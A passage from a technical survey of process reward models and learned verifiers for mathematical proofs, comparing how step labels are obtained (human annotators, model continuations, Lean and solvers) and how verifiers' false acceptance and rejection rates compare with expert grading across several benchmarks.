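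*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced a far larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In most of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mainly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

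Annotators often disagree about how to label steps. Lightman and colleagues required annotators to match the researchers' labels on only 75% of test questions. ProcessBench is a widely used benchmark of solutions in which people marked the first error. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that ProcessBench's developers discarded 30% of the annotated solutions because the annotators did not agree enough.

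Labels for individual steps may not always be necessary. Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models only on whether the final answer was right. The models' step scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels used to train them. The researchers warn that this result may be specific to their simple problems.

### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model called a completer. It starts from the step in question and finishes the solution N times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one:

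score of a step = (continuations that reach the known answer) / N

A developer can train on this score directly or turn it into a yes-or-no label. Wang, Li and colleagues mostly used yes-or-no labels with N = 8, and labelled a step as correct if at least one continuation reached the answer.

The score measures how useful a step is to the completer, which is different from whether the step is valid. Suppose the problem is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and a weak completer makes eight attempts from each of two possible steps:

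| Step | Valid? | Attempts that reach 1/4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cross out the 6 above and below the line, which leaves 1/4." | no | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| "Multiply top and bottom by 7,919, which gives 126,704/506,816." | yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

Crossing out digits is not valid, since it would wrongly turn 16/26 into 1/2, but here it happens to give the right answer, so every continuation succeeds. The multiplication is correct but leaves the completer with numbers it handles badly. A better completer would raise the second score without any change to the step.

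*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) avoids the conflict by assuming that a solution with an incorrect step always ends in a wrong answer. Under this assumption, a step is correct exactly when some solution with the right answer contains it. The crossed-out 6 is a counterexample to the assumption. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes another source of inflated scores. If a continuation corrects an earlier mistake, the faulty step gets the credit.

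Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the yes-or-no labels were right for 86% of them with four continuations per step. Accuracy fell with more continuations, as one would expect if a single success is enough to mark a step correct. If the completer recovers from a faulty step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34% with four attempts, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which deals with software tests, reports correcting 46 of 450 such labels, or about 10%.

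Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how the source of the labels affects the trained model. Using the same 860,000 solutions, they trained one model on continuation labels and another on the verdicts of a larger language model. They trained a third on PRM800K. A ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the model locates the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The last two columns cover Omni-MATH, the hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets.

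| Source of labels | ProcessBench score | First error located (Omni-MATH) | Correct solutions accepted (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 40.1 | 12% | 54% |
| Larger language model | 46.5 | 22% | 95% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 30% | 86% |

The first two models differ only in their labels, yet one falsely rejects 46% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and the other 5%. The higher rate probably arises because the completer seldom solves hard problems even from sound steps, so the model trained on its labels learns to give such steps low scores. Zhang and colleagues also used the models to pick the best of eight solutions, judged only by final answer, so a solution could count as correct however it reached that answer. The ranking reversed on this test, and the model trained on human labels came last, although the three models were within one percentage point of one another.

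Several remedies combine two signals. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuations and the larger model's labels put the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting model did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the larger model's labels. *Athena* (2025) keeps a step's label only if the labels from a weak and a strong completer match. This would remove the label for the multiplication by 7,919 if only the strong completer could handle it, but would keep the label for the crossed-out 6, because both completers would reach 1/4 from there. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one model to estimate separately whether a step is correct and how likely it is to lead to a correct answer.

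### From step scores to one score

Lightman and colleagues multiply a solution's step scores, while Wang, Li and colleagues take the minimum. The mean is another option. The three can rank solutions very differently:

| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 40 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 10 steps, nine scored 0.99 and one 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
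| 40 steps, 39 scored 0.99 and one 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The mean puts the last solution first, although one of its steps has a score near zero. One wrong step invalidates a derivation, so the mean is a poor measure of correctness. The product penalises length, so it ranks the long solution, which has no suspicious steps, below the short one with a step scored 0.20. The product is still the right formula if each score is the true probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, because it then equals the probability that the whole solution is correct. In practice, the choice between product and minimum may matter little. In the main test by Lightman and colleagues, the product led to the right answer on 78.2% of 500 problems and the minimum on 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

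Multiplying scores based on continuations counts the same risk again at every step, because each score already estimates the chance that the rest of the solution will succeed. If that chance stays at one half for ten steps, the product is about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked best for models trained on labels from continuations, whereas the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a larger language model.

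If a proof passes only when the verifier accepts every step, a 1% false rejection rate per step is enough to reject most correct 100-step proofs. With independent errors, such a proof passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 95% of them to pass, the false rejection rate would have to be about one in 2,000. At the 1% rate, a rejection is also weak evidence of a fault. A verifier that catches a faulty step 80% of the time would reject about 93% of 100-step proofs with one faulty step, but also 63% of correct ones.

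The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. With the same 1% error rate, a verifier would pass 99% of correct proofs if it rejected every step of one proof in 100 and no steps in the others, but it would pass none if it wrongly rejected exactly one step in each proof. The share of correct proofs that pass therefore has to be measured on whole proofs, not inferred from the error rate per step.

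### Labels from a solver

Kamoi and colleagues obtained exact labels by having language models write formal solutions. Their method, FoVer, is the one that *VeriBound* tried to explain with a learning-theory bound. Suppose the premises are A → B, B → C and A, and a model writes two steps:

1. From A → B and A, it concludes B. A solver checks whether A → B, A and "not B" can all be true together. They cannot, so the step is correct.
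2. From B and A → B, it concludes C. The solver finds that A and B can be true while C is false, so the step is incorrect.

C does follow from the premises, but by way of B → C, which the second step does not cite.

The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them faulty. Z3 labelled the steps in logic problems from FLD×2, and Isabelle labelled those in formal proofs about simple word problems. Kamoi and colleagues then tested the trained models on the prose solutions in ProcessBench. The probability that a random correct step scored higher than a random faulty one rose from 67% to 77% for a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 76% to 86% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on formal steps can therefore improve judgements of prose, but it can also make a model too strict. One trained model lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44,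 which was harmless there.

### LeanPRM

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, an October paper, use Lean to label prose proofs directly. They began with about 17,800 theorem statements that already existed in Lean, mostly competition-style algebra, inequalities and number theory. Their procedure has two stages:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in one attempt. Each step consists of a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a line of Lean that is meant to carry it out. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so it cannot repair its mistakes, and nobody asks it to make any.
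2. Lean checks the formal lines in order. The sentences before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing one and all later ones get the label "incorrect". A second model call reads Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the syntax is at fault. It may patch a syntax error once. It also discards proofs whose prose and formal lines say different things.

The verifier trains only on the sentences and their labels. The finished corpus has 152,005 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 are correct and 4,264 contain an error.

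Lean checks the formal line, but the label applies to the sentence beside it, so a sound sentence can be labeled incorrect. This happens in one attempt to prove that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. The proof writes n as d · k and then finishes the argument with the fact that x − y always divides xᵐ − yᵐ, taking x = 2ᵈ, y = 1 and m = k. But the Lean line cites the library's version of this fact in a form that the installed version of Mathlib does not accept. Lean correctly rejects the line, and the procedure labels the sound sentence and the two after it as incorrect. The same can happen if a line rewrites an equation in the wrong direction or calls an automatic tactic that cannot find a proof.

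To measure such errors, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took 100 proofs from the pool before final filtering and gave them to Claude Opus 5 without the labels. Claude returned a usable answer for 99. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers also audited the first failing step in 30 proofs for each of six types of error. For the four types that concern the formalisation, Claude judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps of each type to be sound. They then removed every proof whose first failure was one of these four types.

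The filter did not remove all the wrong labels. In each of the two largest remaining types, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds in inequalities, Claude judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The researchers attribute most of these to formal failures that the second model call had misclassified as mathematical. The two types make up roughly half of the remaining incorrect proofs, so if these rates are representative, at least a fifth of the corpus's incorrect proofs have a sound step marked as the first error. The true share is uncertain. Claude is itself a learned verifier and can miss a gap that Lean detects, which would make this estimate too high. But the prompt for the second audit included the fact that a checker had flagged the step, which could have biased Claude toward finding fault and made the estimate too low.

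Errors in the other direction appear to be rarer, since an accepted Lean line normally has a complete formal proof. However, Lean also accepts an unproved claim if the placeholder "sorry" stands in for the proof, and the researchers found one such proof among the correct training examples.

FoVer's labels are exact for the formal text its model trains on, but the model must transfer what it learns to prose. LeanPRM avoids this transfer by training its verifier on the kind of text it will judge, but its labels depend on each sentence matching its formal line, and only a language model has checked that match.

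### Verifiers that write an analysis

Process reward models can also be generative. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found several problems when they simply prompted reasoning models to check solutions step by step. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift the ProcessBench score by three or four points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the output limit without giving a verdict.

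The verifier ThinkPRM learns from examples of good checking. A reasoning model analysed solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept 1,000 analyses that were reasonably short and agreed with the human label at every step. These analyses cover about 8,000 step labels. After training on them, a 14-billion-parameter model scored up to eight points higher on ProcessBench than score-only models trained on about 100 times as many labels. Because the selection compares only verdicts, an analysis that reaches the right verdicts for bad reasons can still enter the training data. Kamoi and colleagues note that writing an analysis often takes several times as much computation as writing the solution.

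Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also train generative verifiers, but with reinforcement learning. The verifier writes its reasoning, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. For a proof with an error, the reward is 0.7 · R, plus 0.3 if the overall verdict is right. R is the share of correct steps labelled correct times the share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only step 6 but gives the right overall verdict, R is 1 · ½ and the reward is 0.65. Because the two shares are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step the same label gets R = 0 on such a proof.

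### What step-level benchmarks show

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on LeanPRM and on PRM800K for the same number of updates and compared both versions with larger commercial models. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 |
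| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 |

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs held out from the corpus, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify contains proofs that are difficult to check, and its score is the average of the verifier's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on faulty ones. The PRMBench column shows how often the verifier located the first error, rather than the benchmark's usual score.

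Training on LeanPRM gave better results than training on PRM800K on three of these four benchmarks, and on a fifth that grades whole proofs. The 14-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the weakest evidence, because the benchmark's labels come from the same procedure as the training data and may contain the same errors. The gain of almost ten points on Hard2Verify is more convincing, but the researchers did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from another source. The gain may therefore come from training on proofs instead of PRM800K's short solutions, rather than from the labels. Another copy of the model, trained to find final answers, improved from 30% to 47.5% on final-answer problems but was no better at checking proofs.

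ProcessBench no longer measures progress among the strongest models. In results Zhang and colleagues published in January 2025, o1-mini scored 87.9, higher than any commercial model in the table, although the prompts were different. Differences in how errors are labeled probably account for part of this. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas LeanPRM marks the first unjustified step. A verifier trained on LeanPRM's convention will therefore often flag an earlier step than the one ProcessBench labels as the error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues consider this the main reason their verifier trails on ProcessBench, but have not tested it directly. On PRMBench, the four strongest verifiers in the table score within two points of one another, although one has only 4 billion parameters. Hard2Verify still separates the small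 models from the large ones.

The commercial models' errors on LeanPRM-Bench also stem partly from the benchmark's labelling convention. Four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, mislabelled the same 26 proofs. One of these proofs stops at the sentence "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i", before reaching its conclusion. All four models accepted this step, which is a definition and so cannot be false, but the benchmark marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect. In another proof, the four models detected a wrong coefficient in an algebraic identity, while a version of the small verifier trained for longer accepted every step.

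## Learned verifiers against expert-graded proofs

Labels from Lean, a solver or a model's continuations substitute for a mathematician's judgement. Several research groups have instead asked people to grade whole proofs written in ordinary language, then compared these grades with the verdicts of learned verifiers. The error rates they found vary widely, partly because the proofs and the graders' standards differ.

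### Error rates on whole proofs

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) took most of its test data from collections that experts had already graded. One of these, ProofBench, supplied 429 proofs of recent competition problems, graded from 0 to 7. The researchers counted a proof as correct if it scored 6 or 7, and about 22% did.

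In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts graded more than 1,300 proofs on a six-value scale between 0 and 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows small gaps in the exposition, and 67.7% passed.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 238 model-generated proofs of competition problems. Two people labelled each proof as correct or incorrect, and 141 (59%) were correct.

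The table gives the two error rates separately. Some of these rates are calculated from accuracies, pass rates and similar figures in papers that do not report the rates themselves.

| Proofs | Share correct | Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 competition proofs | 22% | GPT-OSS-120B | 8% | 21% |
| 1,300 university-level proofs | 68% | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 9% |
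| 1,300 university-level proofs | 68% | DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 12% |
| 1,300 university-level proofs | 68% | Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 2% |
| 238 competition proofs | 59% | Distill-Qwen3-8B | 56% | 9% |
| 238 competition proofs | 59% | ProofVerifier-8B, the same model after further training | 43% | 10% |

DeepSeek-V3 passes 72% of the university-level proofs, the closest of any verifier in that study to the experts' 68%. However, it accepts 40% of the proofs the experts fail and rejects 12% of those they pass, and these errors partly cancel in the overall pass rate. A similar pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a verifier agrees with experts on individual proofs.

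About 17% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepts are wrong. If only one proof in ten were correct, the same error rates would raise this share to 79%. Mahdavi and colleagues found an extreme case when they tried to automate their own grading. They had GPT-OSS-120B generate 48 proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and asked GPT-5, a much stronger model, to judge them. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, so 100% of the proofs it accepted were wrong. Adding a reference solution to the prompt did not fix this, nor did taking a majority vote over five verdicts.

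Newer models do better, at least on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 solutions to competition problems written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts labeled all 1,860 steps, and a solution counts as correct if every step does, which makes 42 of them correct. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86 out of 100, the highest in the comparison by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined the labels in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and found that five of the 42 solutions labeled correct contain a false step or leave out a necessary part of the argument. A human expert confirmed this. A perfect verifier would therefore score only 94 with the original labels, so 86 may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

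The available score for IMO-GradingBench, Luong and colleagues' collection of graded Olympiad proofs, is older. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 50% for Gemini Deep Think, which had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the grades run from 0 to 7, 50% is a better result than it would be on a pass/fail task, but it shows that a model can be much better at solving problems than at grading solutions.

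### How much the instructions matter

A verifier's errors depend heavily on its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions with each of three prompts, and took the majority of five verdicts per proof.

| Instruction in the prompt | Accepted proofs that are wrong | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| review the steps in order and stop at the first error | 58% | 5% |
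| tolerate small mistakes that are easy to fix | 54% | 1% |
| accept only if every step has a rigorous justification | 6% | 55% |

The network has the same mathematical knowledge under all three prompts, but the prompts change how large a gap it accepts in a proof. None of them achieves low rates of both types of error.

Judging the steps separately has a similar effect to the strict prompt. On the 429 proofs from ProofBench, Mahdavi and colleagues had the model divide each proof into steps, judge each step, and accept the proof only if every step passed. False acceptances fell from about 8% to 1%, but false rejections rose from 21% to 64%, since one wrongly flagged step was enough to reject a proof.

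Mahdavi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on about 3,000 expert-graded proofs, which made the prompt matter less. On the 204 competition proofs, the share of wrong proofs among those it accepted fell from 77% to 46%. They also tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers, and half of those solutions ended in the right answer. Of the solutions the model accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% afterwards, a difference within the noise. They suspect that the model mainly learned to notice poor proof style, such as missing justifications, and did not get better at checking the mathematics. This evidence is indirect, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and deserve rejection.

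### Which errors get through

Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 wrong proofs in their test set into three types. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model rejected each type before and after training.

| Type of error | Proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| unjustified assumption | 15 | 53% | 62% |
| incomplete chain of reasoning | 55 | 43% | 57% |
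| invented result | 27 | 41% | 56% |

Their collection of faulty proofs contains typical cases of each type:

- One proof takes a sequence of numbers that approaches 0 and concludes that the values of a function F along the sequence approach F(0). This requires F to be continuous, which the problem does not say.
- Another problem asks for all polynomials that turn every number of the form 11…1 into a number of the same form. The proof describes a family of such polynomials and then merely asserts that there are no others.
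- A third proof concerns greatest common divisors and cites "a theorem by E.J. Cohn" that happens to state exactly what the problem asks for.

After training, the model rejects the three types at nearly the same rate, and with only 15 to 55 proofs per type, the remaining differences are weak evidence that it handles the types differently. It still accepts about 43% of all wrong proofs. The training labels may be one reason. Three language models judged each training proof, five times in total, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. When people checked samples from the batches that went into training, they agreed with these labels 94% of the time on average. But if all three models accept a wrong proof every time, it enters the training data labeled as correct, and the verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

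The wording of a proof also affects a verifier's accuracy. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to rewrite the test proofs in three styles while keeping their logical structure. The trained verifier correctly judged 77% of the originals, 69% of the textbook versions, 68% of the research-article versions, and 58% of the mathematics-forum versions. A verifier that accepted every proof would do about as well on the forum versions, since 59% of the originals are correct. However, forum posts tend to be terse, and Gemini may have cut justifications that a proof needed, in which case the original label no longer applies.

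Some features unrelated to correctness predict experts' verdicts fairly well. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a tiny classifier on numerical summaries of 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. It matched the human labels on 75% of the test proofs, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched them on 71%. A rule that accepts a proof only if it contains a line of dashes and the problem does not mention the word "triangle" reached 65%. Language models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, often separate sections with dashes. Yang and colleagues counted 63% of these test proofs as wrong, so the dashes rule hardly improves on rejecting every proof, but the classifier clearly does. A verifier's accuracy on a collection like this may therefore come partly from such cues. Gonzalez and colleagues found that formatting also weakly affected the verifiers' own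 scores. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

### Rewriting a proof as separate blocks

Two methods from 2026 change the checking procedure and can use an ordinary language model as the verifier. Both can be illustrated with a short, faulty proof that if n is odd and not a multiple of 3, then n² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

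1. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), and both factors are even, so n² − 1 is a multiple of 4.
2. One of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it is not n. So n² − 1 is a multiple of 3, and therefore of 6.
3. Any multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24, so n² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

The claim is true, but step 3 is false, because 12 is a multiple of 4 and 6 but not of 24. A correct proof would use the fact that one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, which makes n² − 1 a multiple of 8 as well as of 3. Step 2 also omits that n² − 1 is even, but the reader can infer this from step 1.

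Barkallah and colleagues call their method pseudo-formalisation. It turns a proof into blocks, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and its proof in ordinary language. A block may use the conclusions of other blocks, but not in a circle, and it may inherit premises from a larger block that contains it. For the example, the result could look like this:

| Block | Premises | Conclusion | Uses | Verdict |
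|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | n is odd | n² − 1 is a multiple of 4 | – | accept |
| B | n is odd and not a multiple of 3 | n² − 1 is a multiple of 6 | A | accept |
| C | m is a multiple of 4 and of 6 | m is a multiple of 24 | – | reject: m = 12 |
| Theorem | n is odd and not a multiple of 3 | n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 | A, B, C | accept, given A, B and C |

A language model writes the blocks, compares them with the original proof and repairs any differences. It then checks each block in a separate call, assuming that the conclusions the block uses are correct. In the example, the call for block C contains only a general statement, with nothing about n, and a single numerical counterexample refutes it. Another call collects the objections, drops those too minor for the desired strictness, and gives the verdict. The user can repeat the procedure and reject the proof if any run rejects it.

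The rewriting is a new source of error. If the model silently changed block C to "a multiple of 8 and of 3", every block would be easy to accept and the mistake would be missing from the rewritten version. The instructions therefore forbid repairs, but only a language model checks whether the rewritten version follows them.

Barkallah and colleagues prove that if the blocks are short and not nested too deeply, the amount of text per call stays bounded however long the proof is. The theorem does not guarantee that the verdicts are right. The hope is that language models make fewer mistakes on short inputs, and one of their examples supports this. A proof for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad first showed that a set could not contain both d and −d for any nonzero number d. Many lines later, it treated this as showing that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. When the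 two statements were side by side in one block, the model detected that the second is stronger.

Using GPT-5.4 mini for both methods, the researchers measured moderate gains for pseudo-formalisation over a verifier that reads the whole proof at once. On Hard2Verify, eight runs of either method found around 90% of the faulty steps, but pseudo-formalisation wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. The researchers also assembled 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Pseudo-formalisation found more of these errors, though roughly 40% were missed by both methods even after eight runs.

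A third test used GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referees judge AI systems' answers. One run of pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors the referees reported, and the whole-proof verifier found 54%. About three quarters of each method's objections matched a referee's. Only three of the 16 proofs are correct, so the test gives almost no evidence of how often either method rejects a correct proof.

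These gains require many more calls. The method turns an average Hard2Verify solution into about ten blocks, and each block needs its own check in addition to the rewriting, the comparison with the original and the final verdict. The final verdict is essential. When the researchers accepted every objection from the block checks without it, the method did worse than the ordinary verifier. Checking the original steps one at a time without rewriting them also worked less well than the full method, especially when the model could not see the rest of the solution.

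### Rejecting only for a confirmed error

Nie and colleagues consider a different use of verifiers, in which an AI system produces many candidate proofs, few of them correct, and experts read those the verifier accepts. Unlike in the setting where a system builds on every accepted step, false rejection is the worse error here, because it may lose a discovery, while a false acceptance only takes some of an expert's time. One-sided verification therefore aims to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping false rejections within a set limit, such as 5% of correct proofs.

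Their method, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from confirming them. On the example it would work as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof in two and each half in two again, unless a part is too small to divide. For each part, and for the whole proof, it lists possible errors. Suppose it reports that step 2 never shows that n² − 1 is even, and that step 3 is false for 12.
2. A second prompt presents one alleged error together with the full proof and asks whether the error is real, and if so whether it is minor or invalidates the proof. The model answers 16 times for each alleged error. Suppose 2 of the 16 answers call the gap in step 2 serious, and all 16 say so of step 3.
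3. The proof's score is the highest count for any alleged error, here 16. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

With a threshold of 16, the system rejects this proof. If the author corrected step 3, only the complaint about step 2 would remain, and the proof would pass with a score of 2. A verifier prompted to find faults will usually report some, and the second stage keeps such complaints from leading the system to reject a correct proof.

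The table shows the share of wrong proofs accepted when at most 5% of correct ones are rejected. All columns use gpt-oss-120b. "Voting" means the model judges the whole proof 16 times.

| Proofs | Wrong / correct | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 / 50 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify, corrected labels | 163 / 37 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
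| First Proof | 59 / 35 | 64% | 42% | 38% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for the test. In a separate check, they set the threshold with 100 other correct Putnam solutions, allowing at most one of them to score above it and be rejected. A filter that wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions would have less than a 4% chance of rejecting so few. With this threshold, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting could not reject anything under this rule, because at least two of the 100 correct solutions had received negative verdicts in all 16 votes.

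Two rejections among 50 correct proofs are compatible with a true rejection rate above 10%, so the check does not establish that the 5% limit holds. In the Putnam data, the correct proofs are official solutions and the wrong ones come from language models, so a verifier might partly be telling the two kinds of author apart. The First Proof set mixes human and AI proofs, and the gain there is smaller but still clear. The 5% limit applies only to correct proofs that resemble those used to set the threshold, so a correct proof in an unusual style may face a higher risk of rejection.

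A proof that passes the verifier can still be wrong. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate proofs, 20 of them correct, and the verifier has the error rates from the separate Putnam check. About 19 correct and 220 wrong proofs would pass. Experts would then read about 12 proofs for each correct one, instead of 50 without the filter, but 92% of the proofs they read would still be wrong.

OSVerify used roughly 187,000 tokens (words and word fragments) per solution on Hard2Verify, about half of them to confirm or dismiss alleged errors. Voting would reject fewer wrong proofs with the same number of tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting rejected 41% of the wrong proofs and OSVerify rejected 86%, again with thresholds chosen on the test data. OSVerify cannot reject a proof for an error that its first stage doesn't list. This was already the main limit on Hard2Verify,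 so training the second stage did not help there. Pseudo-formalisation provides a better search for errors, which can raise this limit. When Nie and colleagues used its block checks to propose errors and their own second stage to confirm them, they rejected 94% of wrong Hard2Verify solutions, compared with 90% for voting with the block checks alone.

### What the graders agree on

All these error rates are calculated as if the human verdict were correct, but human graders also disagree with each other. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into reference solutions for the six problems of the 2025 USAMO to produce 48 solutions of varying quality. Two annotators graded each one from 0 to 7. Their grades matched on 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%.

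The annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.76. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Language models stayed below 0.70 when they had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave slightly too few. With only 48 solutions, the gap between the best model and the annotators is uncertain, but the gap is large when models have no reference solution.

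Switching model graders can change a result more than switching human graders would. In *MathNet* (2026), the same Claude Opus 4.5 solutions to 35 problems scored 31% when GPT-4.1 graded them and 72% when LLaMA-4 did. Human experts gave them 47%, and four model graders averaged 46%. That match was partly luck, because on a set of GPT-5 solutions all four model graders gave higher scores than the experts, averaging 87% against 77%.

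Some disagreements come from oversights that a second look is enough to settle. One of the five Hard2Verify solutions that Nie and colleagues relabelled is about a rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The original annotators had marked as correct a step concluding that every dividing line must then run all the way across. But if one rectangle fills the top half and two others sit side by side in the bottom half, the line between those two stops in the middle, and no three rectangles share a corner.

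Other disagreements would remain even if everyone read carefully, because they concern how much an author may leave out. In practice, an informal proof counts as correct if a competent reader could fill its gaps. Nie and colleagues include this standard in the instructions for finding errors. A missing justification counts as an error only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply it by standard methods. By this rule, the gap in step 2 of the example is harmless. But the rule doesn't define a competent reader. A number theorist could prove the whole claim about n² − 1, so the claim might need no proof in a research paper, while a student who wrote only "clearly" in an exam would get no points.

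Gonzalez and colleagues found that whether models grade more strictly or more leniently than experts depends on the subject. In complex analysis, experts allowed proofs to omit routine steps, but several models deducted points for the omissions. In combinatorics, the models were too generous, often toward arguments that looked rigorous but contained errors. A single instruction to be stricter or more lenient would therefore improve the models' grading in one field and worsen it in the other.

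Even when proofs have fixed grades, researchers must decide which grades count as correct. For the proofs in ProofBench, Mahdavi and colleagues require at least 6 of 7 points and Yang and colleagues require all 7, so accepting a 6-point proof is right in the first study and a false acceptance in the second. For their test on First Proof, Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs that all referees judged essentially flawless or all referees judged to need major revisions. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases in which a verifier's standard matters most.

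Research papers often fall between these two categories. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found a mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes and also confirmed that the main conclusions held after correction. A verifier that must answer "correct" or "incorrect" can't describe such a paper accurately, whereas a list of confirmed errors shows what to repair.

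## Selection and training against a learned verifier

Error rates measured on a fixed set of expert-graded proofs describe how the verifier performs on that set. A developer may then run the verifier on new proofs, keep the proofs with the best scores, or train a model to write proofs that score well. All three uses change which proofs the verifier judges, and therefore the share of accepted proofs that are wrong.

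### From a test set to a selected proof

Let c be the share of proofs that are correct, t the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. The verifier accepts a share ct of all proofs rightly and (1 − c)f wrongly, so the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

(1 − c)f / (ct + (1 − c)f).

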